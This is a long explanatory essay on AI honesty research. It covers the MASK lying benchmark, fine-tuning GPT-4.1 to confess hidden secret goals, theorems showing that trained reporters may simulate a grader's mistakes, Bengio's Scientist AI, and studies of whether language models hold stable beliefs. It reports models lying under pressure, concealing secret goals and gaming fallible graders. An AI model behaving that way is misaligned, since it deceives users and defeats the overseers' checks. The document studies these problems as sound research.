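Evans and colleagues doubted that anyone could check whether an arbitrary AI system is honest. The MASK benchmark is meant to do this for language models by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For its public leaderboard, *MASK*, Scale Labs uses 500 of the benchmark's 1,500 scenarios and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them.

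The test asks the model a neutral question three times, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo, then asks two related questions. It records a belief only if all the answers are consistent. In a separate conversation, the test pressures the model to say otherwise, for example by asking it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. In 27% of the private scenarios, the developer's instructions supply the fact and encourage the model to tell the user something else, so the test doesn't need to ask about beliefs. Another language model then identifies which position the tested model took each time.

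The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie. In October 2026, the top two models on the leaderboard scored about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 60%.

These scores overstate the models' honesty because they count evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief as not lying. Scale Labs puts such cases at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If the figure is 30% for a model that scores 96%, the model lies in 4% of all cases and states its belief in 66%. It therefore lies in about 6% of the cases where it has a belief and takes a position. For a model that scores 60%, the same calculation gives 40 lies for every 30 honest statements, a lie rate of 57%.

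Counting a missing belief as honest also creates the loophole that Evans and colleagues feared. A model that changed its neutral answer every time could say anything under pressure without MASK recording a lie. Larger models give consistent answers more often, so smaller ones get more undeserved credit, which probably exaggerates the finding that models trained with more computing power were less honest. When the benchmark's developers tried other ways of scoring honesty, the trend was weaker but still negative, and they are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

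*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a June 2026 preview of one researcher's results, extends the comparison to seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computing power. Most of the new models were about as honest as the earlier pattern would suggest, or less honest, but two of the most accurate were much more honest. So a highly accurate model can be honest, but a developer who tested only accuracy couldn't tell whether its model was honest.

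Most lies under MASK's definition would also break a truthfulness rule, because a model that contradicts a true belief usually says something false. The standards differ when the model's belief is false. A model that sincerely repeats a common misconception under pressure is honest by MASK's definition, but Evans and colleagues would call the statement negligent if similar systems knew it was false.

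Some evidence supports MASK's verdicts. After GPT-4o made statements under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it whether each statement was true, using a question designed to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive replies, GPT-4o's answers agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

### Training a model on truths it doesn't believe

Models can also learn to make such admissions more readily. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about simple facts, two for each of 385 high-school-level questions. In one version, the model answers correctly, and when the user asks whether that answer was true, it says yes. In the other, it answers incorrectly and says no when asked.

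They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal and told it never to reveal the goal. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, although the tickets cost far more. When the researchers questioned the original GPT-4.1 afterward, it always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and rarely confessed to a goal it didn't have. A combined score for these two kinds of accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

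In the simple questions, the truth and the model's belief nearly always coincide. To separate them, Li and colleagues turned to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and picked ones that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They treated that answer as the model's belief and built two training sets:

- In one set, the admissions matched the truth. After the correct answer, the model learned to say that its response was true, and after its own usual wrong answer, it learned to say that its response was false.
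- In the other set, the admissions matched the model's belief. It learned to stand by its usual wrong answer and to disown the correct one.

After training on the true admissions, the model mostly stopped confessing its secret goals. Training on the admissions that matched its belief brought back much of the effect, but not all. These admissions taught the model to say false things about the exam questions, but still made it more forthcoming about itself.

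The likely explanation is that when a model is wrong about a question, training it on the true label rewards it for contradicting its own belief. ARC's direct translator is penalized in the same way when a trick fools the AI but not the labeler. Li and colleagues' result suggests that the damage can spread, because labels on obscure exam questions changed how the model answered questions about its own goals.

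The test was extreme because the selection made almost every label in the first set contradict the model's belief. If a model is wrong about 8% of the questions in an ordinary training set, 92% of the true labels match its beliefs, and the harm might be much smaller. Some of the confessions may also reflect disobedience. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the model followed the developer 72% of the time before fine-tuning on the original 770 conversations and 61% afterward. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but doubt it was the main cause.

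True labels are still useful for teaching a model facts, but they are risky when they change what it says without changing what it believes. Trainers who know that a model is wrong about something could teach it the fact first and leave the question out of its honesty training until its neutral answers have changed. Evans and colleagues' negligence rule would exclude some of these questions anyway, since it doesn't cover mistakes that no AI of the time could have avoided. But if a rival's model knows the answer, the mistake counts as negligent under the rule, and a developer who trains directly against the mistake may teach the model to misreport its beliefs.

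## The case that accuracy and honesty can be secured together

Training on true labels teaches a model to misreport its beliefs only where those beliefs are wrong. If a model were right about everything people asked it, its honest answers would all be true, and developers wouldn't have to choose between accuracy and honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that sufficiently capable systems reach this point under certain conditions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators are trying to design a system that gets close to it by estimating probabilities and declining to answer some questions.

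### When every honest answer is true

Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's honest answers about a variable, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, will be exactly the true ones if the agent has enough information and is capable enough. Of their two football referees, the one whose linesmen are right 99% of the time lacks information, and the one who wrongly suspects a bribe lacks capability.

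An agent has enough information when its observations leave only one possible answer, according to a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues start from the condition of being "in a position to correctly guess", which sounds weaker, and prove that the two are equivalent. The first referee doesn't have enough information in this sense, even though he makes the right call 99 times in 100.

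They measure capability by *regret*, the average reward that an agent gives up compared with the best possible policy. Regret has to stay low in the agent's usual environment and in every altered version of it, provided the agent knows about the change. For example, someone might force a variable to take a certain value, reverse it, or toss a coin to decide whether to interfere.

This demand matters because Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent with low regret under all these changes must have learned approximately how the variables in its environment affect one another. They prove this by reconstructing that knowledge from the agent's choices.

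A small case shows how (the figures are invented). An AI system gets one point for correctly saying whether a vault contains a fake diamond, and it has nothing to go on except the base rate of fakes, which is 10%. Its best answer is "no fake". Now someone announces that they will put a fake in the vault with probability m, and will otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a fake becomes

m + (1 − m) × 0.1,

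which reaches 50% when m is 4/9, or about 44%. A system that always gives the best answer will switch to "fake" at exactly that point. An observer who sees it switch there can work out that the base rate is 10%, without looking inside the system or asking it for a probability. Richens and Everitt's proof extends this idea to whole networks of variables, recovering which ones influence which others and how strongly.

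The system doesn't have to be perfect. If its accuracy may fall up to two percentage points short of the best possible, it must switch when the true chance of a fake is between 49% and 51%. The observer will then calculate a base rate between 8.2% and 11.8%. Halving the permitted shortfall, or regret, roughly halves this range. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error shrinks in proportion to regret once regret is small. They also recovered models from simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, though each environment had only two hidden yes/no variables.

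Friedl and colleagues then argue that when regret is low enough, the agent's probabilities are close to those of a correct model. Given the agent's observations, the correct model assigns the true answer a probability of 1, so the agent must assign it a probability close to 1. When that probability is above one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess, so an honest agent will give it.

The agent needs lower regret to answer reliably when the evidence is rarer. Suppose its probability for each combination of an observation and a yes/no answer is off by at most 0.001. When it sees something that happens on one night in ten, it will give the true answer a probability of at least 99%. But if the observation happens on only one night in a thousand, the error could be as large as the true probability, so the agent's best guess could be wrong. An ingenious new theft is likely to produce such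 rare evidence, and the agent would have to be far more capable to be sure of answering correctly.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem also depends on several assumptions about the agent and its task:

- **Shared variables.** The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch.
- **No mistakes about observations.** The agent never misreads its own inputs. A hacked camera doesn't break this assumption, because the agent can be right about every pixel and still have to work out whether the picture shows the room. A system that garbled part of the footage would break it.
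- **Perfect use of information.** Friedl and colleagues set aside limits on computing power. If a robber leaves a note encrypted with a public key, the note and the key together determine the message. The agent therefore has enough information to read it, although no feasible computer could.
- **Low regret under every change.** Nobody can test an agent against every possible change, and even superhuman Go programs make errors that weaker players can exploit.
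- **Answers that don't affect the world.** Richens and Everitt's proof covers tasks such as classification, where a decision affects only the score. The SmartVault's AI also chooses actions that affect the diamond. Friedl and colleagues point to a partial extension to tasks like this.
- **Variables that matter to the reward.** Richens and Everitt recover the variables that influence the agent's reward, and they exclude finely tuned environments where a variable never changes which policy is best. The undetectable counterfeits therefore fall outside the result.

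The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its capability condition. If an agent's task is answering questions, assuming low regret under every change is close to assuming that it already answers correctly everywhere. The theorem is more informative about an agent that learned its skills from another task, such as forecasting video. If that agent copes with a wide range of changes, that is a reason to expect it has accurate beliefs about whatever affects its forecasts. No current system comes near meeting the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is better evidence about whether beliefs get more accurate as capability grows than about how accurate any particular model is.

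### Why rewarding the truth can still produce a simulator

An agent with true beliefs can still misreport them. Friedl and colleagues accept that a reward for truth encourages honesty when the grader is infallible. If a video review checks every decision after the match and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, his best policy is to report his best guess, even if it is sometimes wrong. Economists have designed many such schemes, but they work only while somebody rewards correct answers, and ELK requires an agent that stays honest when nobody can check.

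Real graders make mistakes, and an agent can gain by copying them if they are predictable. If a grader marks a random 10% of answers wrongly, an honest agent scores 90% and no policy does better. But if those errors all come from mistaking a certain kind of glass for diamond, an agent that copies the mistake scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent can learn to predict the grader's mistakes in training, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest and simulates the grader.

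Their impossibility theorem covers the more hopeful case where the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. It generalizes the tie between ARC's two reporters by showing that a training method that does not distinguish between agents with perfect scores may produce the simulator. Their example is an agent trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle, deliberately planted bugs. Even an agent with a flawless model of the code could call code with such a bug "correct", because it had learned to predict the engineer's labels.

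The two theorems are compatible because capability can remove belief error while leaving report error unchanged. The impossibility theorem doesn't show that the simulator is likely, and it applies only to methods that evaluate agents by their behavior and don't favor some successful agents over others. A method based on an agent's internal workings, or one that reliably favored honest agents for some other reason, could avoid this result.

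### Separating facts from what people say

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using training data to secure both accuracy and honesty. Its system, the Scientist AI, would learn to treat describing the world and predicting what people say as separate tasks. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it.

The first step is *contextualization*, in which software rewrites the training data as a collection of true statements. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of executed code go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, a Flat Earth Society website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, so the dataset records that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim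 itself is.

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. Models trained directly on that text would tend to repeat the claims. A system trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people making them, but nothing in particular would lead it to treat the claims as true.

The truth of each claim then becomes a latent variable. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed x, a component called the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. The main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that x is true. The Predictor is therefore trained to assess facts even in fields where the data contain few verified ones. Afterward, a user can ask whether x is true, and separately what a person would say about x.

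### Training toward a Bayesian posterior

The Predictor's target is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement deserves given some starting assumptions and all the data. In symbols,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, Dₙ is a dataset of n records, and P₀ is the *prior*, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior over possible causal models of the world that gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

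The vault's misprinted manual shows how this differs from repeating a source. Suppose the manual gives the alarm's weight limit as 5 kg, and an online notice corrects this to 3 kg. Assume that these are the only possibilities and that they start out equally likely. Manuals misstate the limit 1% of the time, and half of those mistakes lead to a correction. A mistaken "correction" follows 0.1% of accurate manuals. (These figures are invented too.)

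- If the limit is 3 kg, the probability of seeing both documents is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.
- If the limit is 5 kg, it is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099.

The posterior probability that the limit is 3 kg is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%. An honest Predictor would report that figure instead of picking one of the documents to believe.

Nobody can calculate a posterior over everything that people might ask, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the network matches the posterior on every question, but they don't supply a finished one. Such an objective would avoid the impossibility theorem, because a simulator whose answers differed from the posterior would no longer get a perfect score. Developers can't compare the Predictor with the posterior directly, so they would have to rely on indirect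 checks, such as whether its probabilities are consistent with one another and with the data.

### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor accurate if it approaches the posterior, interprets questions as people intend them, and avoids unjustified confidence. Their argument has four parts.

Contextualization gives the Predictor a well-defined thing to learn, because every record in the data is true. The next part of the argument is that facts will explain most of the data. If a chemical compound really has some property, that one fact can explain reports about it by many authors in many languages. A model that treated each report separately would need a much longer description, so the prior would give it a lower probability. This part of the argument is offered as an assumption that should be tested.

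They then assume that as training continues, the Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions that users ask. From this they prove the last part, which they call *epistemic caution*. If the Predictor is within five percentage points of the posterior on almost every question, it will almost never give a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. The proof is only a few lines long because the assumption about training already puts the Predictor close to the posterior.

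None of this guarantees that the posterior is right. To guarantee that, Bengio and colleagues also assume that the system can express a correct causal model and that the data become informative enough to identify whatever observations could reveal about it. Even then, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and only for questions that observations can settle.

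### The argument for safety

Training might produce a dangerous Predictor well before it nears that limit. Bengio and colleagues worry that a Predictor could develop a hidden goal and distort its probabilities to achieve it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes it true by playing badly for Brazil. To avoid creating such a goal, training must never reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, though the Predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences.

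The finished system also has a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the risk of a harm the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would make at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The system therefore returns "no prediction".

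The safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same loss at the start of training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

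Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, over 100 risky exchanges with each. A guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 exchanges. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

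Real errors may be far from independent. A Predictor that underestimated the danger of flattery could approve all 10,000 exchanges because of one false belief. Bengio and colleagues' theorem shows what has to be small but does not prove that it is. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favors dangerous Predictors, but they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

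The safety argument also leaves out most belief error. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or computing power. They measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so they must also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough. In the earlier diamond example, one plan leaves cracks too fine for the camera to detect. If nothing in the data reveals the cracks, the posterior may rate the plan as safe, and a Predictor that agrees won't count as dangerous.

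### Withholding knowledge without lying

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that such a system could be safe enough even if it didn't report everything it knew. He proposed using the Predictor to label a statement true if its probability is close enough to 1, false if it is close enough to 0, and unknown otherwise.

The system would learn from statements whose truth people have established for certain. At worst, Bengio argued, it would learn to call something true or false only when humans could have deduced the answer, and would answer "unknown" otherwise. It might then withhold knowledge, but given enough data and computing power, people could trust whatever it asserted with high confidence.

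Most questions about safety concern uncertain events, so Bengio rephrases them as questions about the posterior. Whether a plan will lose the diamond may be uncertain, but "the posterior probability that this plan will lose the diamond is below 1 in 1,000" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false. The owner would carry out a plan only if the system called this statement true. An answer of "unknown" could make the owner reject a good plan, but it wouldn't lead them to carry out a bad one.

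ARC wouldn't regard this as a solution, because a model that knows the diamond is gone has a better answer than "unknown". A system that answered "unknown" about most useful plans would also lose to less cautious competitors, which is why ARC insisted on comparable performance. Rejecting a plan is safe only when doing nothing is safe. If a robber is already drilling into the vault, the owner needs to know which response will work.

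The argument also depends on a human simulator answering "unknown" when people can't tell what is true, whereas ARC's simulator confidently answers "yes" when a hacked camera shows a diamond. The simulator's answer therefore depends largely on how contextualization describes the footage. If the data record only that the camera produced the image, a system that copies human caution might answer "unknown". But if they record "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a fact whenever an image looks convincing, the system may learn to do the same with a hacked image.

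Asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meaning of a latent variable could drift. "The diamond is in the vault" might come to mean something like "reliable sources would report that the diamond is in the vault". Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement's meaning has to fit many paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory reports at once. Exposed frauds and retracted papers would help, because they show that what sources report can differ from the facts. But if no one has ever exposed a certain kind of deception, the data favor the intended meaning less strongly. This is the human simulator problem again, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the design only partially mitigates ELK. The network might also have beliefs that it cannot express as statements.

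### Limited computing power, priors and evidence

With limited training, the Predictor will be overconfident about some questions. Bengio and colleagues expect such questions to become rare among those users typically ask, but a search for the best plan doesn't select typical questions. If the Predictor is badly overconfident about one plan in a million and the search considers ten million, about ten such plans will turn up, and the search will tend to favor them, as it did the plan that cracked the diamond.

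A wrong prior can also reverse an answer. In the example of the vault's manual, suppose the system assumes that 1% of accurate manuals are followed by a mistaken correction, instead of 0.1%. The probability that the limit is 3 kg falls from 83% to 34%, so an honest best guess changes from 3 kg to 5 kg. Data about thousands of other manuals would eventually correct this assumption, but if the wrong prior were about a new kind of theft, the data needed to correct it might not arrive until after the diamond was stolen.

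Some questions stay unsettled no matter how much data of a given kind the system has. The earlier vault predictor put the chance of an undetectable counterfeit at 1 in 10,000, when the true rate was 1 in 100. A Scientist AI with a broad prior might do better by giving, say, a 10% probability to the possibility that thieves had a new fake and were using it at the higher rate. It would then put the chance of a swap at

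0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109.

At that probability, a $1,000 inspection of a $1 million diamond saves $1,090 on average, so it is just worth paying for. But if the prior gave the new fake only a 5% probability, the average saving would be $595, and the company would skip the inspection. The company can't tell from footage which prior is better, and uncertainty protects it only if its prior gives the new fake a high enough probability.

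### Progress toward a working system

Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm for it. They leave empirical tests to future work and suggest several. For example, researchers could check whether the Predictor gives the same answer when they paraphrase or translate a question, and whether it distinguishes a claim's truth from the fact that someone made it.

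Fornasiere and colleagues say the project is underway, with each component being tested at increasing scale. They also plan to train the system on questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer, but they say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

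None of these publications reports an experiment on a complete Scientist AI, so the case for it remains theoretical. An especially useful experiment would ask about facts that researchers know but every source in the training data gets wrong, even though other evidence in the data points to the truth. A system that had learned only to predict what people say would repeat the sources' mistake, while one that approximated the posterior well should at least express doubt.

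## The case that models may have no settled beliefs to report

So far, each SmartVault answer has fallen into one of four groups, depending on whether the belief behind it was true and whether the answer reported that belief faithfully. This assumes that every answer has a belief behind it. But a model's picture of the world could be confused. It might contain concepts that match nothing real, or several conflicting estimates with no overall verdict. There might then be no fact about what the model "knows", so even a perfect reporter would have nothing to report.

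### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a language model would need before it made sense to talk about its beliefs. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar on either one and seeing which bet they pick. A language model can't collect the dollar and may have no preference for money, but researchers can read and alter its internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for something that marks claims as true or false and helps determine what it writes. One tool for this is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

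They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right on questions that people can check and that the model ought to know.
- **Coherence.** It gives compatible verdicts on related claims. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim doesn't change the verdict.
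- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it. If researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false, the model should give worse advice about rain.

No single standard is enough to identify a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that scored well on simple factual claims. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated claims, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that was merely correlated with truth in the original claims. Requiring coherence rules out that mistake but allows others, because a representation of what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as a representation of what is true.

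A representation of what the SmartVault's owner would conclude from the video would also be accurate on every question the owner can check. The standard of use is the best way to distinguish it from the predictor's own beliefs, because if the owner is only watching, altering this representation shouldn't change the predictor's forecast of what happens in the room.

Accuracy is an odd requirement, since beliefs can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but nobody knows which falsehoods a model should reasonably have picked up from most of the internet. They also think that true beliefs, if a model has any, should help explain why it performs so well. They compare the problem to understanding someone who speaks an unknown language. The listener starts by assuming the speaker is right about whether it is raining,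 and can find out only later that the speaker is wrong about monetary policy. Similarly, they want a method that works for true beliefs before anyone extends it to false ones.

It may be difficult to tell whether a probe that reads a model's beliefs on easy questions still does so on harder ones. Suppose a probe has been right on thousands of easy questions, then marks "this diamond is real" as true when the stone is counterfeit. The probe may have correctly read a false belief, or it may be tracking something else, such as whether the stone would look real to people. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because the verdict is wrong in both. Researchers could distinguish them by showing uniformity, meaning that the representation works the same way for diamonds as for the easy questions. But Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity, and Marks and Tegmark found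 that the pattern of activations marking truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets the standards. They don't think it would be very useful, in that case, to say that the models have beliefs.

### Several pictures of the same vault

A model with clear beliefs may also contain many representations that aren't its own beliefs. To forecast a robbery, the SmartVault's predictor may need to represent what the robber and the guard each think is in the vault. On the easy cases used for training, the guard's beliefs mostly match the predictor's. A reporter that had learned to report the guard's beliefs would do as well as the direct translator until a robber fooled the guard.

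Researchers could check for this mistake by altering the representation that the reporter reads so that it marks the diamond as missing. If the representation encodes what the guard believes, the predictor should then forecast that the guard raises the alarm while the diamond sits on its pedestal. If it encodes the predictor's own belief, the predictor should forecast an empty pedestal.

This test assumes that the predictor relies on a single picture of what is happening. Suppose that one part of the network tracks the light reflected from the pedestal, while another tracks how people move. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the first part still represents a diamond on the pedestal, while the second represents a man leaving with something heavy in his bag. Both parts contribute to the forecast, but nothing in the network combines them into a conclusion about where the diamond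 is. A reporter could answer from whichever part was usually right in training, but it would be reporting a belief that the predictor doesn't have.

It is also unclear what a model believes when it does not represent the answer explicitly. Suppose the owner asks whether anyone has entered the vault since midnight. The predictor may have no variable for that, but if it represents the door as shut at every moment, a reporter could fairly infer "no". If the predictor has never represented the ventilation shaft, however, it is unclear whether the predictor believes that nobody came in that way or the reporter is guessing. People constantly make such inferences about one another and have a rough sense of when they are fair, but nobody has comparable rules for neural networks.

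### Viruses and miasma

In an example from ARC's report, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people questioning it blame *miasma*, or bad air. The direct translator has to work out the value of "miasma" from facts about viruses. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way people can explain such a cluster. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real caused the cluster. If a bioterrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, they would want it to say no, even though people might see the same pattern. Narrow elicitation doesn't strictly require either answer.

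Miasma is a fairly tidy mismatch. Christiano and colleagues worry far more about messy ones, where a person would recognize few of the model's categories as concepts.

The example is more troubling in reverse. Suppose a hospital's AI has learned something like the miasma theory from records of ventilation, smells and illness. A doctor asks it, "Is a virus present in this room?" The AI has a variable for bad air, which it uses to predict who will fall ill, but none for viruses. Several answers have some claim to be honest:

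- "Yes" whenever the air is bad. This follows ARC's treatment of the party, where the word refers to whatever is really causing the illness.
- "No" in every room. Nothing in the AI's picture of the world is a microscopic particle that copies itself inside cells.
- "The air in this room is likely to make people ill." This describes the AI's picture well but doesn't answer the question.

We can't use Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty to choose between these answers, because it assumes that the AI and the doctor share the same variables. ARC's condition doesn't help either, because the AI doesn't know that any of the answers is worse than the others.

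Suppose the virus is in 100 of the hospital's 1,000 rooms, and the air is bad in 110 rooms, 80 of which also have the virus. (The figures are invented.) Answering "yes" when the air is bad and "no" otherwise is wrong in the 30 rooms with bad air and no virus and the 20 with the virus and good air. Answering "no" everywhere is wrong in 100 rooms. Answering by air quality is therefore right 95% of the time, so it looks like a good translation of a slightly inaccurate belief.

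The translation looks worse once the doctor acts on it. If she asks whether airing the room will get rid of the virus, the translated answer is "yes", because airing a room removes bad air, but the virus may be on the door handle.

A more faithful translation wouldn't help. Take two freshly aired rooms, one with the virus on its door handle and one without, and suppose that the AI represents both in the same way. If s(w) is its representation of room w, then s(w₁) = s(w₂), and a reporter f that relies only on this representation must give the same answer to both:

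f(s(w₁)) = f(s(w₂)).

The true answers differ, so the reporter is wrong about one of the rooms. It could do better by finding in the hospital's records that a coughing patient had used the handle, and reasoning as a doctor would. But then it would be a human simulator, and its answers would give the doctor more information about the virus and less about what the AI's predictions were based on.

The AI in this example still has many settled beliefs. If the doctor asks whether patients in well-aired rooms can catch flu from a door handle, its answer is a clear and false "no". Questions about what will happen, or what would happen if somebody did something, often make sense under both theories. By asking enough of them, the doctor could discover that the AI believes in something like miasma, even though it has no good answer to her question about viruses.

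### Whether one number can explain a model's choices

Today's language models are trained on plenty of text about viruses, so the more immediate question is whether their answers reflect any stable belief. If they do, the same belief should show up across a model's different answers and actions.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a medical condition. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, with five repetitions, and tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning).

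Their main test is whether the stated probability includes everything the model's decision reveals about the patient's condition. In an invented example, a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses 40 of the 100 with heart disease. Of those 40, 20 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the model's decisions partly separate the sick patients from the healthy ones, so they used information that the stated probability left out.

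All 16 combinations of task and model failed this test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the model's stated probability, and then again with its decision added. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama, but only about 5% or 6% for the other three models.

They also tested whether a higher stated probability of illness went with choices that make more sense for a sick patient. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, and most of the rest were inconclusive. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it states, because a capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

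Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a model's belief from many answers rather than one. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decision prompts posed the same choice in different words. For example, one told the model to act if the probability was above one third, another offered a bet that would win two points or lose one, and a third counted a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. An agent that cares only about the average result should use the same one-third threshold in all three.

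Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. For yes/no decision j,

log-odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z),

where αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that prompt. They required βⱼ to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

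For highly capable models, these predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, one stated probability also achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the belief inferred from many answers. For example, if the inferred belief ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would rank more than 86% correctly. The stated probability was a much poorer summary for weak models, whose behavior also changed with the wording of the prompt. They often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

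These results are good evidence that capable models have something like beliefs about yes/no questions put in familiar terms. The failures Yamin and colleagues found are consistent with this, since the gaps in the stronger models were mostly small. But if a model always answered as a typical doctor would, whatever it believed about the patient, its answers could fit a single hidden number just as well. The same is true of the AI that believes in miasma. It could learn to give a 73% probability of a virus whenever the air was bad, and bet accordingly, without having the concept of a virus.

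The hidden number can also differ between two runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several separate times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning it had just produced. What a model believes may be more definite after a particular line of reasoning than it is in general.

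### Beliefs that change with the conversation

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini at the start of a conversation that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept answering as Qwen and was very hard to convince otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed about itself.

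This is a problem for the MASK benchmark, because if the pressure changes a model's belief, an answer that contradicts its neutral one may still be honest. MASK's own scenarios seem to have a weaker effect. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. Its beliefs probably hadn't changed in those scenarios, though a model that is roleplaying may not be trying to mislead anyone either.

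Smith and colleagues explain why beliefs are harder to identify in language models than in animals. If a dog wants food and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes that there is food in the kitchen. People are often unsure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In an ordinary conversation the model only talks, so there is no separate action to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools or write software may give better evidence of beliefs.

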